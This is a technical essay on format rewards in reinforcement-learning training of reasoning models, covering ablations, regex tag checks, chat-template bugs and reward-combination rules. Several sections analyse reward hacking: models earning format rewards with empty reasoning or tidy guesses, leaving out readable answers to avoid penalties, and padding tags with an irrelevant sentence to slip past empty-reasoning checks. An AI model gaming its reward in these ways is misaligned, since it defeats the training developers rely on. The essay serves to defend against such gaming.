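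Sometimes the training itself needs a clear boundary between the reasoning and the answer. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025; not the *SimpleRL-Zoo* team) trained Qwen3 base models on both checkable problems and open-ended requests. A reward model scored the open-ended responses, and the models began to write ever longer answers with little reasoning behind them. The team added a length penalty that starts when the text in the answer tags is more than 512 tokens longer than the text in the thinking tags and reaches its maximum at a difference of 2,048. A program can't compute this penalty without reliable tags, and the team kept an additive format reward with a weight of 0.5.

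A format reward can also provide a signal when no rollout is correct. Suppose that 5% of a model's rollouts use the tags and 20% of those are right. Under strict extraction, only 1% of rollouts receive the accuracy reward, and a group of eight has about an 8% chance of containing at least one. With a format reward, a group also provides a signal whenever some rollouts use the tags and others don't, which happens about 34% of the time. If 80% of rollouts used the tags, the accuracy reward alone would provide a signal in about 75% of groups, and the format reward would add much less.

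Sampling more rollouts also helps. Hu and colleagues used 64 per problem, which in the 5% example would raise the chance of at least one rewarded rollout from 8% to 47%. This takes more computation but doesn't reward wrong answers for being formatted correctly.

This early signal is useful only if learning the format leads towards right answers. Xin and colleagues found that it did so for about the first 15 training steps, on a model that could already do maths. On problems the model cannot solve, a format reward can only teach layout, and it may favour a quick guess in the right tags over an unfinished attempt at a solution.

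The third argument is that a format reward can teach the model to stop after its answer. Base models often carry on, for example by inventing another question, and Zeng and colleagues report that early in training they often fail to stop. A check that the response ends properly can correct this, though a check for think tags alone does not. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a loose format check led to endless garbled text after the answer, and requiring an end-of-text token fixed it.

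### Experiments that remove only the format reward

When Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field in May 2025, they found no rigorous ablation of the format reward. Several have appeared since, but most concern images or video, and many take up only a paragraph or a small table in an appendix. Most show that removing the reward makes little difference if the starting model already uses the tags correctly.

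*Video-ToC* (2026), on reasoning about videos, found that removing the format reward barely changed scores on three benchmarks. The model scored 66.1, 65.0 and 58.6 without it, and 66.2, 64.7 and 58.6 with it. Every test response followed the format either way. Format could still affect the correctness reward, because the checker could give zero to a correct answer outside the answer tags. *STVG-R1* (2026), on locating objects in videos, reports almost identical training curves with and without the format reward, because its starting model, Qwen2.5-VL, already supported the tags. *TPRU* (2026) trained a model from the same family without the format reward and found that performance dropped only marginally.

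In two text-based projects, the format reward had a small effect. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) found no substantial change in final performance without it, although responses shortened slightly more during training. *RewardAnything* (2025), which trains models to judge responses against written principles, attributes the small effect to its accuracy reward, which implicitly requires the right format. It suggests that the explicit format reward mainly helps with stability and speed.

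The format reward appears to matter more in some other settings. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models to solve maths problems while reasoning in several languages. Their total reward was accuracy plus format, each worth 0 or 1. After an ablation on MGSM, a multilingual set of grade-school maths problems, they called the format reward crucial for valid final answers. Without it, the models often skipped reasoning steps, added irrelevant text or repeated themselves during training, particularly in languages such as Thai and Swahili, and in the smallest, 1.5-billion-parameter model.

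Some of this effect may be unrelated to the tags. The format check used by Wu and colleagues also required at least 100 characters of reasoning, to stop the model from jumping straight to an answer. Removing the format reward also removed this safeguard against skipped reasoning. A run that kept the minimum length but dropped the layout requirement would show how much each contributed.

In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the ablation closest to zero RL on text-only maths. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 13 prompt templates at once, some asking for think and answer tags and others for a separate section that checks the work. The templates with special tags had matching format rewards. The accuracy checker read only the boxed answer, so the accuracy reward did not depend on whether the model used the tags.

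Without the format rewards, the model largely ignored the templates' instructions and wrote ordinary free-form solutions. Its accuracy stayed below that of the full method throughout, and training collapsed at about 1,500 steps, while the run with format rewards was still improving after 2,000. This is good evidence that a model may not learn a structure it isn't rewarded for. But the method depends on variety, most of which is lost when the model ignores the templates. Lu and colleagues also report that the usual methods with a single template collapse after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps. Removing the format rewards therefore seems to have reduced their method to something like ordinary training, so the ablation doesn't show that ordinary training needs a format reward.

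Removing the format reward lowered scores in two unrelated projects with the same name, but by different amounts. *ATLAS* (2026), a visual reasoning model, dropped 1.3 points from 51.3 because its final answers became harder to parse. *Atlas* (2026), in which a model coordinates other models and tools, dropped 6.1 points, from 59.4% to 53.3%. The model wrote malformed tool calls, and the resulting failures carried over into later steps.

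In *Atlas*, the format reward helped considerably with tool calls, which seems to conflict with an argument in *InftyThink+* (2026). In *InftyThink+*, a model reasons in rounds, and a program must parse each round before the next can begin. A broken format ends the process and forfeits the task reward, so a separate format reward would be largely redundant. The same reasoning should apply to malformed tool calls. The format reward may have helped in *Atlas* because a failed task doesn't reveal which of the model's many calls was malformed, while a format reward responds to the mistake itself. Losing the task reward may then be a large enough penalty to discourage mistakes in principle, but too indirect for the model to learn from quickly.

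DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained a very large base model with a single template and an additive reward for think tags. None of these ablations repeats that set-up with only the think-tag reward removed. The near-zero results come mainly from models that could already use the tags, so they are a poor guide to a base model that can't.

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a base model the format before reinforcement learning (RL), but the choice of examples matters. *SimpleRL-Zoo* fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on a general instruction dataset for different lengths of time, then applied the same RL. The best average score after RL was 49.6 with no fine-tuning, 48.2 after 10 steps, 44.6 after 20 and 38.9 after 200. Fine-tuning on short maths solutions also lowered the performance that later RL could reach. The paper suggests that examples with long reasoning might avoid this problem, and DeepSeek-R1's training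 did begin with such examples. Still, ordinary fine-tuning looks like a poor way to teach a model a few tags, because it can reduce performance after RL.

### A decision procedure

A short test before the main run can largely settle whether a separate format reward is needed. The checks below start with those that take the least effort, and the sample sizes and step counts are rules of thumb.

1. List everything that will use the tags during or after training, such as an interface that hides the reasoning, a length penalty or a parser for tool calls. If nothing will, use flexible extraction and leave out the format reward.

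2. Sample the starting model on a few hundred training problems, with the exact prompt and group size planned for training. Record format compliance, accuracy under strict extraction and accuracy under flexible extraction. If flexible accuracy is much higher than strict accuracy, the model can solve the problems but puts its answers in the wrong place. Try other prompts before changing the reward, including one that already contains the opening tag.

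3. Check whether the accuracy reward depends on the structure that later steps need. A checker that reads only from answer tags puts no direct pressure on the model to close its think tag. If the required structure falls outside what the checker reads, either widen the check or plan for a format reward.

4. If the accuracy reward does depend on the structure, count the groups with at least one rollout that is both right and readable. The small GSM8K model began one run with 10% of its rollouts in that category, which would give about 57% of groups of eight a signal if all problems were equally hard. Real problems vary in difficulty, which lowers the share, so count the sampled groups directly. If most of them contain such a rollout, strict extraction is probably enough. If very few do, easier problems or more rollouts may help, and a format reward is worth trying for the early steps.

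5. If supervised fine-tuning has already brought compliance close to 100%, start without a format reward, since nearly every rollout would receive it. Keep recording compliance, particularly with flexible extraction, because the model can lose the habit.

6. If the answer is still unclear, train for 60 to 100 steps on the accuracy reward alone. Should compliance level off below what later steps need, repeat the run from the same starting model with a format reward added. Keep the reward only if compliance improves and accuracy under flexible extraction does not fall.

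## Writing the format check

The rule that awards a format reward is usually a few lines of code, and small choices in those lines determine which responses training reinforces. Two checks can both be written to require "reasoning in think tags, answer in answer tags" and still give different results on much of a model's output.

### From a loose check to a strict one

Most checks either count tags or use a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns in text. The steps below start with the loosest check, and each one after that adds a requirement.

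1. An opening think tag appears somewhere in the response, with a closing one after it. This accepts a response that states its answer first and adds a tagged sentence of reasoning later.

2. The pattern covers the whole response, so the opening think tag has to come first. Some patterns of this kind leave the ending open and accept anything after the reasoning.

3. Each tag appears exactly once, and the tags come in the right order. A whole-response pattern doesn't guarantee this, because the gap it leaves for the reasoning or the answer may itself contain more tags.

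4. The tags have something between them. The simplest test strips out spaces and line breaks and checks that some text remains. A stricter one sets a minimum length, like the 100 characters of reasoning that Wu and colleagues required, or tests the form of the answer. In *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains models to operate graphical interfaces, the answer block must parse as structured data with prescribed fields.

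5. Nothing follows the last closing tag, except perhaps a line break.

6. The response ends with an end-of-sequence token, the special token a model produces when it has finished. The text alone often can't show this, because software usually removes the token when it converts the output to text. In the open-source training library TRL, reward functions also receive each response as a list of token numbers, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, so a check can look at the last one.

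Models that use tools may need another rule. In *Veri-R1* (2025), a model verifies claims by searching for evidence. Whenever it writes a search tag, the system adds the results inside information tags. The format check rejects any information tag that doesn't directly follow a search tag, since the model must have written that tag itself, presumably with invented evidence.

The table shows how counting tags and matching a pattern differ on a few short responses to the question "What is 12 × 3?" Lu and colleagues count tags, and for one of their templates they give 0.25 for each of the four think and answer tags that appears exactly once. The pattern comes from an example in Hugging Face's documentation and must match the whole response, from the opening think tag to the closing answer tag. THINK and /THINK stand for the opening and closing think tags, ANSWER and /ANSWER for the answer tags,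 and ↵ for a line break. The spaces are only for legibility.

| Response | Tag count | Whole-response pattern |
|---|---|---|
| THINK ↵ 12 × 3 = 36 ↵ /THINK ↵ ANSWER ↵ 36 ↵ /ANSWER | 1 | 0 |
| ANSWER 36 /ANSWER THINK 12 × 3 = 36 /THINK | 1 | 0 |
| THINK 12 × 3 = 36 /THINK ANSWER 36 /ANSWER What is 15 × 4? THINK 15 × 4 = 60 /THINK ANSWER 60 /ANSWER | 0 | 1 |
| THINK /THINK ANSWER 36 /ANSWER | 1 | 1 |

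The pattern wrongly rejects the first response. In Python's regular expressions, the wildcard doesn't match a line break unless the programmer sets a flag, and the example doesn't set it. Setting the flag wouldn't be enough here, because the pattern also requires the answer tag to come directly after the closing think tag. With this check, a model that reasons over several lines would earn almost no format reward. The few rewards would go to reasoning that fits on one line, which is likely to be short.

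The second response gives its answer before the reasoning. The tag count misses this because it doesn't check order. Lu and colleagues consider this safe because their models learned the right order without such a check. In the third response, the model invents a new question and answers it, as base models often do. The pattern accepts this because the part that matches the answer can extend to the last closing tag. Both checks accept the fourth response, even though its reasoning is empty, and only a test of the contents would catch that.

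Line breaks can also cause the opposite error. Some of the templates used by Lu and colleagues put each tag on its own line, and the checks for those templates count a tag only if its line breaks are present. A response written on one line would score 0, although it would pass the documentation example. The check has to match the prompt's layout, including its line breaks.

### What TRL's built-in check accepts

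TRL also includes a ready-made function, think_format_reward. According to Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*, it returns 1.0 if think tags enclose the reasoning and 0.0 otherwise. It ignores answer tags. The documentation site Mintlify gives the underlying pattern, which requires the text to start with an opening think tag, contain no second opening think tag, and include a closing think tag. Any text can follow the closing tag.

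Hugging Face's tests for the function list five responses that should pass and nine that should fail. Reasoning may span one line or several and may contain other tags. Empty reasoning also passes, which is a deliberate choice, since the tests include this case. The function rejects responses with a missing opening or closing tag, text before the opening tag, or nested or repeated think blocks.

The pattern also accepts responses with a second closing tag and responses that end after the reasoning without giving an answer, and the tests cover neither case. For the four responses in the table, the function would return 1, 0, 0 and 1, which is sensible for all but the empty one.

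Another TRL function, reasoning_accuracy_reward, builds part of the format check into the accuracy reward. According to Mintlify, it discards everything up to the last closing think tag and looks for the answer in what remains. A response without a closing tag scores 0, even if it contains the correct boxed answer. This strict extraction encourages the model to close its think tag without a separate format reward. The function doesn't require an opening tag, which is useful when the prompt already supplies one.

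### Getting the model to stop

TRL's built-in check puts no condition on how a response ends. *Ring-Zero*, published in July 2026, describes a run in which a similarly loose check failed. The team applied zero RL to two base models, with 104 billion and one trillion parameters. The total reward was the sum of the accuracy reward and the format reward, each 0 or 1, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The team compared two format checks on the 104-billion-parameter model. Format A required only a pair of think tags, with the answer as free text after them. Format B required closed think and answer tags, followed by an end-of-sequence token. With Format A, responses quickly grew longer while the reward stagnated. The team read the responses and found endless garbled text after the answers. Format B prevented this, and the team used it in every stage of training.

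Garbled text after a correct answer gets no reward of its own, but the answer still reinforces it because the whole rollout shares one advantage. The first stage of training in *Ring-Zero* may have made this worse. To encourage long reasoning, it summed the loss over all tokens without dividing by response length, which gives a long correct response more influence than a short one. In a separate comparison, dividing by length kept responses from growing. Format A might therefore do less damage with a different loss, but *Ring-Zero* didn't test that combination.

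Format B adds both answer tags and the end-of-sequence token, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The token is more likely to have helped, since the problem was that responses didn't stop. The paper is also unclear about how strong the penalty was. It says that only properly terminated rollouts receive any credit, but if the two rewards are simply added, a correct response that never stops would still earn the accuracy reward. Either the accuracy checker also required a finished response, or the whole reward depended on passing the format check.

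Lu and colleagues tried another way to stop the same kind of trailing gibberish, giving a format reward of 0 if more than 70 characters followed the last boxed answer. They report that this rule could cause training to collapse early and substantially reduce performance. In their experience, simple additive checks often work best, while complicated conditions and regular expressions can lower accuracy.

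These results don't necessarily conflict. Format B rewards the model for stopping at a clear point, the closing tag, whereas the character limit also fails correct solutions that end with a long sentence. The character-limit rule also looks for the last box, so gibberish can pass if it ends with another box. Still, the models differ greatly in size (Lu and colleagues trained models with fewer than 2 billion parameters), and neither paper isolates the cause. If a model keeps writing after its answer, a check for the end-of-sequence token seems the better option to try first.

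Larger models may need less help with other kinds of structure. In *Ring-Zero*, the 104-billion-parameter model needed a hand-designed reward to learn to organise its reasoning and check its work. The trillion-parameter model learned to do both without one, though it was still trained with the format reward for the tags.

### All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

An all-or-nothing check gives the same score to a response with three of the four tags as to one with none. This makes the reward easy to interpret, but a model that rarely produces the full format gets little to learn from.

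Suppose a model gets each of four tags right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all four right in 0.8% of rollouts ($0.3^4 \approx 0.008$), so a group of eight has about a 6% chance of containing at least one rollout that an all-or-nothing check would reward. If the check instead gives 0.25 for each correct tag, nearly every group contains rollouts with different scores, which gives the model something to learn from. Real tags are not independent. If a model always writes either the whole template or none of it, partial credit gives the same scores as an all-or-nothing check.

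The number of tags to count depends on the prompt. When the prompt already includes the opening think tag, Lu and colleagues give a third of the format reward for each of the other three tags.

*Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses a more detailed scheme for responses with separate blocks for perception, thinking and the answer. Each of the six tags earns 0.5 if it appears exactly once and loses 0.5 otherwise. Putting the tags in the right order adds 1. Starting with the correct tag adds 0.5 and failing to do so subtracts 1, and the same applies to ending with the correct tag. A perfect response therefore scores 5 and plain text scores −5. A response missing only the closing think tag scores 3, because it loses the point for order and gets −0.5 instead of 0.5 for that tag. A near miss therefore scores much higher than plain text. How much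 the format score matters relative to the accuracy reward depends on the weights.

Partial credit can also keep a model from learning the whole format. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares two rewards for outputs that have to satisfy two constraints. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only when both were met. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could teach it only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both.

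GRPO's arithmetic suggests how this might happen with tags. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight meets both constraints, four meet only the easier one, and three meet neither.

| Rollout | Advantage with partial credit | Advantage with all-or-nothing scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Both constraints (1 rollout) | +1.89 | +2.65 |
| Easier constraint only (4 rollouts) | +0.38 each | −0.38 each |
| Neither constraint (3 rollouts) | −1.13 each | −0.38 each |

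With partial credit, the update reinforces the four half-right rollouts, and their combined advantage of 1.51 is close to the 1.89 of the fully correct one. Half-right responses may then become so common that the model rarely samples a fully correct one. All-or-nothing scoring discourages half-right responses. But if no rollout in the group met both constraints, the model would learn nothing from all-or-nothing scoring, while it would at least learn the easier constraint from partial credit.

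*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* also reports the opposite outcome. In some cases where one constraint was much easier than the other, the model quickly learned both with partial credit, even though the all-or-nothing reward failed. The better choice depends on the task and the model. For tags, a reasonable approach is to use all-or-nothing scoring if most groups already contain a fully compliant rollout, and partial credit if almost none do. If compliance with one tag then stays low while the others approach 100%, the model has probably learned only the easier part of the format.

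### When a correct response cannot pass

A format reward can also stay at zero because of an error in the software around the model. In February 2025, developers at Open R1, Hugging Face's open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, noticed that Qwen and Llama models learned the format almost immediately, while smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output didn't seem to follow it at all. In *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models and RL format reward*, the developer lewtun traced the problem to the chat template, the code that turns a list of messages into the single string a model reads.

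DeepSeek's template can break a format check in two ways. First, it puts the opening think tag at the end of the prompt, so the tag is missing from the model's output, which is all the reward function receives. Second, when the software passes a finished response back through the template, the template deletes everything up to and including the closing think tag. In one example, the model was asked for 1 + 1 and produced its reasoning, a closing think tag and a boxed 2, but only the text after the tag remained after this step. A check applied at that point would find no think tags.

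Either of these is enough to make a correct response fail. TRL's built-in function would have the first problem too, because its tests reject responses without an opening tag. Similarly, Mintlify's *think parser* advises against using Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models with ThinkParser, a tool that separates reasoning from answers, because those models' think tags are parsed out automatically.

A format reward that is always 0 cancels out and does no direct harm if it is added to the correctness reward, but if it gates the correctness reward, no correct answer will ever earn credit.

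The Open R1 developers discussed several remedies. The simplest is to add the missing opening tag to the response before checking it. Another is to change the chat template so that it keeps the reasoning, and the project later let users supply their own template. Removing the opening tag from the prompt is riskier because, as one developer noted, the models then tend to return to the format they used before DeepSeek's fine-tuning. lewtun also suggested that these models probably didn't need a format reward, since they already separated their reasoning from their answers. The check had also required answer tags, which the models don't normally write unless instructed to in the system prompt.

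The code that adds the missing tag also changes the rule, because it uses a flag that makes the end-of-text marker match the end of any line. The closing think tag therefore only has to end a line, and any text may follow on later lines. This works when the check covers only think tags, but a check meant to forbid text after the answer would accept such text on later lines if it used the same flag.

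A reward can stay at zero even when the software works correctly. In the same discussion, another developer described training SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct with and without a warm-up, an initial period when the learning rate rises gradually. With the warm-up, the model learned both the format and the task. Without it, the accuracy reward rose faster but the format reward stayed at zero. The large early updates may have reinforced untagged answers before the model had produced enough tagged ones to learn from.

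A quick test can show whether the code or the model is causing a format reward of 0. The test sends a few handwritten responses, some that should pass and some that should fail, through exactly the same steps as real rollouts, including the chat template. If a response that should pass scores 0, the fault is in the code. If the examples score as they should and the model's reward is still 0, the model isn't producing the format, and partial credit, a different prompt or a warm-up may help.

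### One format or several

Most projects train with a single template and one matching check. Lu and colleagues used 13 templates in the same run. Some specified think and answer tags, some free-form solutions, and some a separate section for checking the work. A few required a fixed phrase before the final answer, and the check for those tested only whether the phrase appeared exactly once.

For each problem, the program picks one template at random and uses it for the whole group, so that the rollouts being compared have the same instructions and format check. With a free-form template, every response gets a format reward of 1, which cancels out within the group.

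The table compares this method with training on a single template, using average scores over five maths benchmarks. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that allows larger increases in a token's probability and drops the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Lu and colleagues' method makes the same two changes, so DAPO is the fairer comparison.

| Starting model | GRPO, one template | DAPO, one template | Several templates |
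|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 42.6 | 44.1 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.8 | 54.4 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.7 | 53.9 | 56.2 |

The gains over DAPO range from 1.1 to 3.8 points. They may be somewhat too high, because the team reported the checkpoint from each run that scored best on the test benchmarks. The runs with several templates lasted longest before collapsing, so they had more checkpoints to choose from. The reported error ranges cover repeated tests of the same trained model, not repeated training runs.

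Lu and colleagues suggest that varying the template keeps the model from adapting too closely to one prompt and one check. Consistent with this, the trained Qwen2.5-Math model scored about the same whichever template the test used. The DeepSeek model benefited from a larger set of 35 templates, 23 of them written by another language model. However, the team removed the templates that included instructions to check its work, because its responses already showed a great deal of self-doubt and those templates slightly lowered its accuracy.

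A single format is simpler when one program will read all of the output, because each additional template needs its own check and tests. Several formats are worth trying when users will prompt the model in different ways, or when long runs with one template keep collapsing. So far, the evidence for using several formats comes from small models trained on one set of maths problems.

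## Choosing how to combine the two rewards

The accuracy check and the format check each score a rollout, but the trainer needs a single number. The rule that combines the scores determines whether a right answer in the wrong format still gets credit, and how much credit a wrong answer gets for following the format. Many projects make the format reward smaller than the accuracy reward. This helps, but training can still favour well-formatted guesses over real attempts to solve the problem.

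### The main rules

Let $a$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $f$ be 1 if the response passes the format check and 0 if it fails, and let $w$ be the weight of the format term.

| Rule | Total reward | Right, formatted | Right, unformatted | Wrong, formatted | Wrong, unformatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | $a + f$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | $a + wf$ | 1 + w | 1 | w | 0 |
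| Deducted penalty | $a - w(1 - f)$ | 1 | 1 − w | 0 | −w |
| Gate | $af$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate with a format bonus | $f(a + w)$ | 1 + w | 0 | w | 0 |
| Replacing penalty | $af - w(1 - f)$ | 1 | −w | 0 | −w |
| Bonus for right answers only | $a(1 + wf)$ | 1 + w | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every rule gives the highest reward to a correct answer in the right format. The rules differ in how they rank a correct answer in the wrong format against an incorrect answer in the right format. The equal sum gives both the same reward. The weighted sum ranks the correct answer higher if w is below 1 and the incorrect answer higher if w is above 1. A plain gate gives both 0. A gate with a format bonus, however small, ranks the incorrect answer higher.

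Under GRPO, the two penalties are equivalent to two of the other options, because subtracting a constant from every reward makes no difference to training, as explained earlier. A deducted penalty gives the same rewards as the weighted sum, minus w in every column. A replacing penalty, which overrides the accuracy reward instead of reducing it, gives the same rewards as a gate with a bonus, also minus w. *SimpleRL-Zoo* used a replacing penalty. "We penalise bad format by 0.5" is an incomplete description of a reward, because a right answer in the wrong format gets 0.5 under a deducted penalty and −0.5 under a replacing one.

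The formula in the code can also be misleading, because strict extraction turns a weighted sum into a gate for the answer tags.

*What Broke & Why* recommends the last rule in the table as a fix for models that collect format rewards without solving anything. But under this rule, a group with no right answers provides no signal about the format, so the rule can't help a model that rarely solves the problems.

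### Weights in published designs

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The format check acts as a gate, because the program compares the answer with the solution only if the response passes the check. Passing also adds a format bonus of 1, while failing subtracts 1. The answer score is 2 for a full match, −1.5 for a mismatch and −2 for an answer that is missing or unreadable. In code that uses these scores, a response that fails the format check also gets the −2, for a total of −3, even if it contains the right answer.

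*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* adopted this scheme with much smaller rewards. A response earns 0.1 for passing the format check and, only if it passes, another 1 for a right answer. The paper says this design can "decouple surface-level formatting from content correctness". The code does score the two separately, but a right answer in broken tags still earns nothing. *Implment Reward Function for Dataset*, a documentation page for the open-source training library verl, describes a similar reward for GSM8K, where the model must put its answer after four hash marks. A correct answer earns 1 point, the correct format alone earns 0.1, and the wrong format earns 0.

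Other projects add the scores. *Veri-R1*, the claim-checking model, gives 2 points for the right verdict, 1 for the format and up to 1 for citing the right evidence. It also has a gate based on evidence. If a claim is supported or refuted, a correct verdict earns its full 2 points only when the model has cited all of the reference evidence. It earns 1 point when the model has cited more than half of the evidence, and none otherwise. A correct guess with no evidence therefore scores the same as a wrong verdict, which a format check could not ensure.

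*LMM-R1* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which works with models that take images as well as text, multiplies the format reward by a coefficient α and adds the accuracy reward. Neither the description of the reward nor the table of hyperparameters gives a value for α, so a reader can't tell whether a right answer without tags scores higher than a wrong answer with them.

Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, give 1.0 for a right answer and build the format score from six parts:

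- a closing think tag earns 0.375
- text after the reasoning earns another 0.375
- an invented user turn costs 0.75
- empty reasoning costs 0.6
- heavy repetition costs 0.5
- missing or unclosed tags cost 0.3

The next table compares these designs on a common scale. The relative weight is the reward a wrong answer gains by passing the format check, divided by the reward a formatted answer gains by being correct. For *Veri-R1*, the table leaves out the evidence reward and assumes the verdict earns full credit. For *Structure Over Scale*, "unformatted" means a response with no closing think tag, which presumably earns neither bonus.

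| Design | Right, formatted | Right, unformatted | Wrong, formatted | Wrong, unformatted | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Xie and colleagues | 3 | −3 | −0.5 | −3 | 0.71 |
| *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* | 1.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| verl, GSM8K example | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| *Veri-R1* | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
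| *LMM-R1*, Zhang and colleagues | 1 + α | 1 | α | 0 | α |
| Kazakov and Javat | 1.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.30 | 1.05 |

The last row is surprising, because Kazakov and Javat capped the format bonus at 0.75, below the 1.0 for accuracy, so that correctness would come first. But the cap doesn't limit the penalties. A right answer without a closing think tag scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.70, slightly less than the 0.75 for a well-formatted wrong answer. If the response also repeats itself, the score drops to 0.20. Right answers always outscore wrong ones only if the range of the format score is smaller than the accuracy reward. Here, a missing tag alone lowers the format score by 1.05, from 0.75 to −0.30.

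None of these projects compared its reward weights with alternatives. *Structure Over Scale* used the same reward in every run, and accuracy on its main benchmark ranged from 2.3% to 84.0% depending on how the team updated the model's parameters. *Logic-RL* raised average accuracy on its puzzles from 19% to 89%, which shows that a gate with a large format term can work, but the conditions were favourable. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, and Xie and colleagues recommend ending the prompt with the opening think tag, which makes the format much easier to follow.

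### Penalties for wrong answers

Some designs also subtract points for a wrong answer, so the format penalty has to be even larger. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) train models to alternate ordinary reasoning with formal proofs that a program checks. A right answer earns about W points, less a deduction for length, and a wrong one loses W. A response with a format violation, such as no extractable answer, loses β × W instead. Well-formed responses also receive a small structure bonus.

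Whether format takes priority over correctness, as the team wants, depends on β. Suppose W is 1, β is 0.5 and there is no structure bonus. A well-formed wrong answer then scores −1, while a response with no readable answer scores only −0.5. If a model is right with probability p, a well-formed attempt earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. This exceeds −0.5 only when p is above 25%, so on harder problems the model would earn more by leaving out a readable answer.

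To rule this out, β must be greater than 1 minus the structure bonus divided by W. *Logic-RL* avoids the problem easily because it scores a formatted wrong answer at −0.5 and an unformatted response at −3.

### When a tidy guess pays better than reasoning

The comparison so far has been between single responses, but training raises the average reward, which also depends on how often each way of responding passes each check.

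Suppose a model can respond in two ways. It can leave the think tags empty and guess, which always passes the format check and is right 5% of the time. Or it can reason properly, which is right 25% of the time but passes the format check only 70% of the time, because the other 30% of responses reach the length limit before they finish. With a weighted sum, the average rewards are

$$\text{empty: } 0.05 + w \qquad\qquad \text{real: } 0.25 + 0.70w$$

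Real reasoning earns more than guessing only if its 0.20 advantage in correctness reward exceeds its 0.30w disadvantage in format reward, so the format weight w has to be below about 0.67. At a weight of 0.5, reasoning earns 0.60 and guessing earns 0.55. If the two rewards are added with equal weight, guessing earns 1.05 and reasoning earns 0.95, even though guessing is right only a fifth as often.

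In general, if the more accurate style has accuracy $A_1$ and pass rate $F_1$, and the tidier style has $A_2$ and $F_2$, the more accurate one earns more when

$$w < \frac{A_1 - A_2}{F_2 - F_1}$$

The limit on the weight is the accuracy lost by using the tidy style divided by the compliance gained. If the more accurate style passes the check at least as often, any positive weight is safe. In the earlier invented video example, which compared guessing directly with inspecting frames, the limit is 0.17 / 0.40, or about 0.43.

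The following table shows the same two styles applied to the published scores, assuming that the unfinished responses contain no answer and that the format check accepts empty reasoning.

| Scores from | Empty reasoning | Real reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Xie and colleagues | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 1.05 | 0.95 |
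| Kazakov and Javat, without the penalty for empty reasoning | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Kazakov and Javat, with it | 0.20 | 0.69 |

Only the first of these designs is safe through its weights alone. Kazakov and Javat's is safe mainly because it deducts 0.6 for empty reasoning; the cap of 0.75 contributes little. Xie and colleagues also relied on the format check, which they tightened until it required genuine reasoning in the thinking section. Both protections depend on recognising empty reasoning. A model could avoid a penalty that applies only to empty tags by writing one short, irrelevant sentence between them.

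In a weighted sum, capping the format score at a weight w below 1 ensures that every right response outscores every wrong one. Average format scores then differ by at most w, so a style that is less accurate by more than w can't earn more on average. That limit is 10 percentage points of accuracy with a weight of 0.1, but 75 points with a weight of 0.75, which is hardly a safeguard. Within the limit, the less accurate style can still earn more, and in the example a weight of 0.75 favours the guess.

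The break-even weight also depends on the problem. If real reasoning solves a hard problem only 8% of the time and guessing still succeeds 5% of the time, the break-even weight falls to 0.03 / 0.30 = 0.10, so even the small bonuses in the tables are at or near it. If real reasoning improves to 50%, the break-even weight rises to 1.5. A weight that is harmless late in training may therefore do damage at the start or on the hardest problems.

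A higher length limit may help more than a lower weight. If it raised the pass rate of real reasoning from 70% to 90% and left accuracy at 25%, the break-even weight would rise from 0.67 to 2. Some of the additional responses that finish would probably also be correct, which would raise the break-even weight further.

Gating does not solve the problem if wrong answers in the right format still get a bonus. In the example, every right answer comes from a finished response, so a gate with a format bonus has the same limit of 0.67 as the weighted sum. If format failures were unrelated to correctness, only 17.5% of the real attempts would be both right and formatted (0.25 × 0.70), and the limit would drop to 0.42. A plain gate gives wrong answers no reward, so real reasoning averages 0.25 and guessing 0.05. Adding a format bonus only to right answers keeps this five-to-one ratio at any weight.

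All of these figures are averages of raw rewards, before GRPO rescales them within each group.

### A sweep of the format weight

*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested several weights for the format reward while training Qwen2.5 models to answer factual questions using a search engine. The model writes each query inside search tags, and a badly tagged query never reaches the search engine. Search tags therefore affect whether the model can do the task at all, unlike think tags in mathematics.

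Their reward is 1 for a right answer in the correct format, 1 − λ for a right answer in the wrong format, λ for a wrong answer in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. This is a weighted average of the two scores:

$$R = (1 - \lambda)a + \lambda f$$

Dividing this reward by 1 − λ gives the weighted sum above, with $w = \lambda / (1 - \lambda)$. The team tried λ values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which correspond to weights of 0.25, 0.67, 1.5 and 4. At the two higher settings, a correctly formatted wrong answer scores more than an incorrectly formatted right one.

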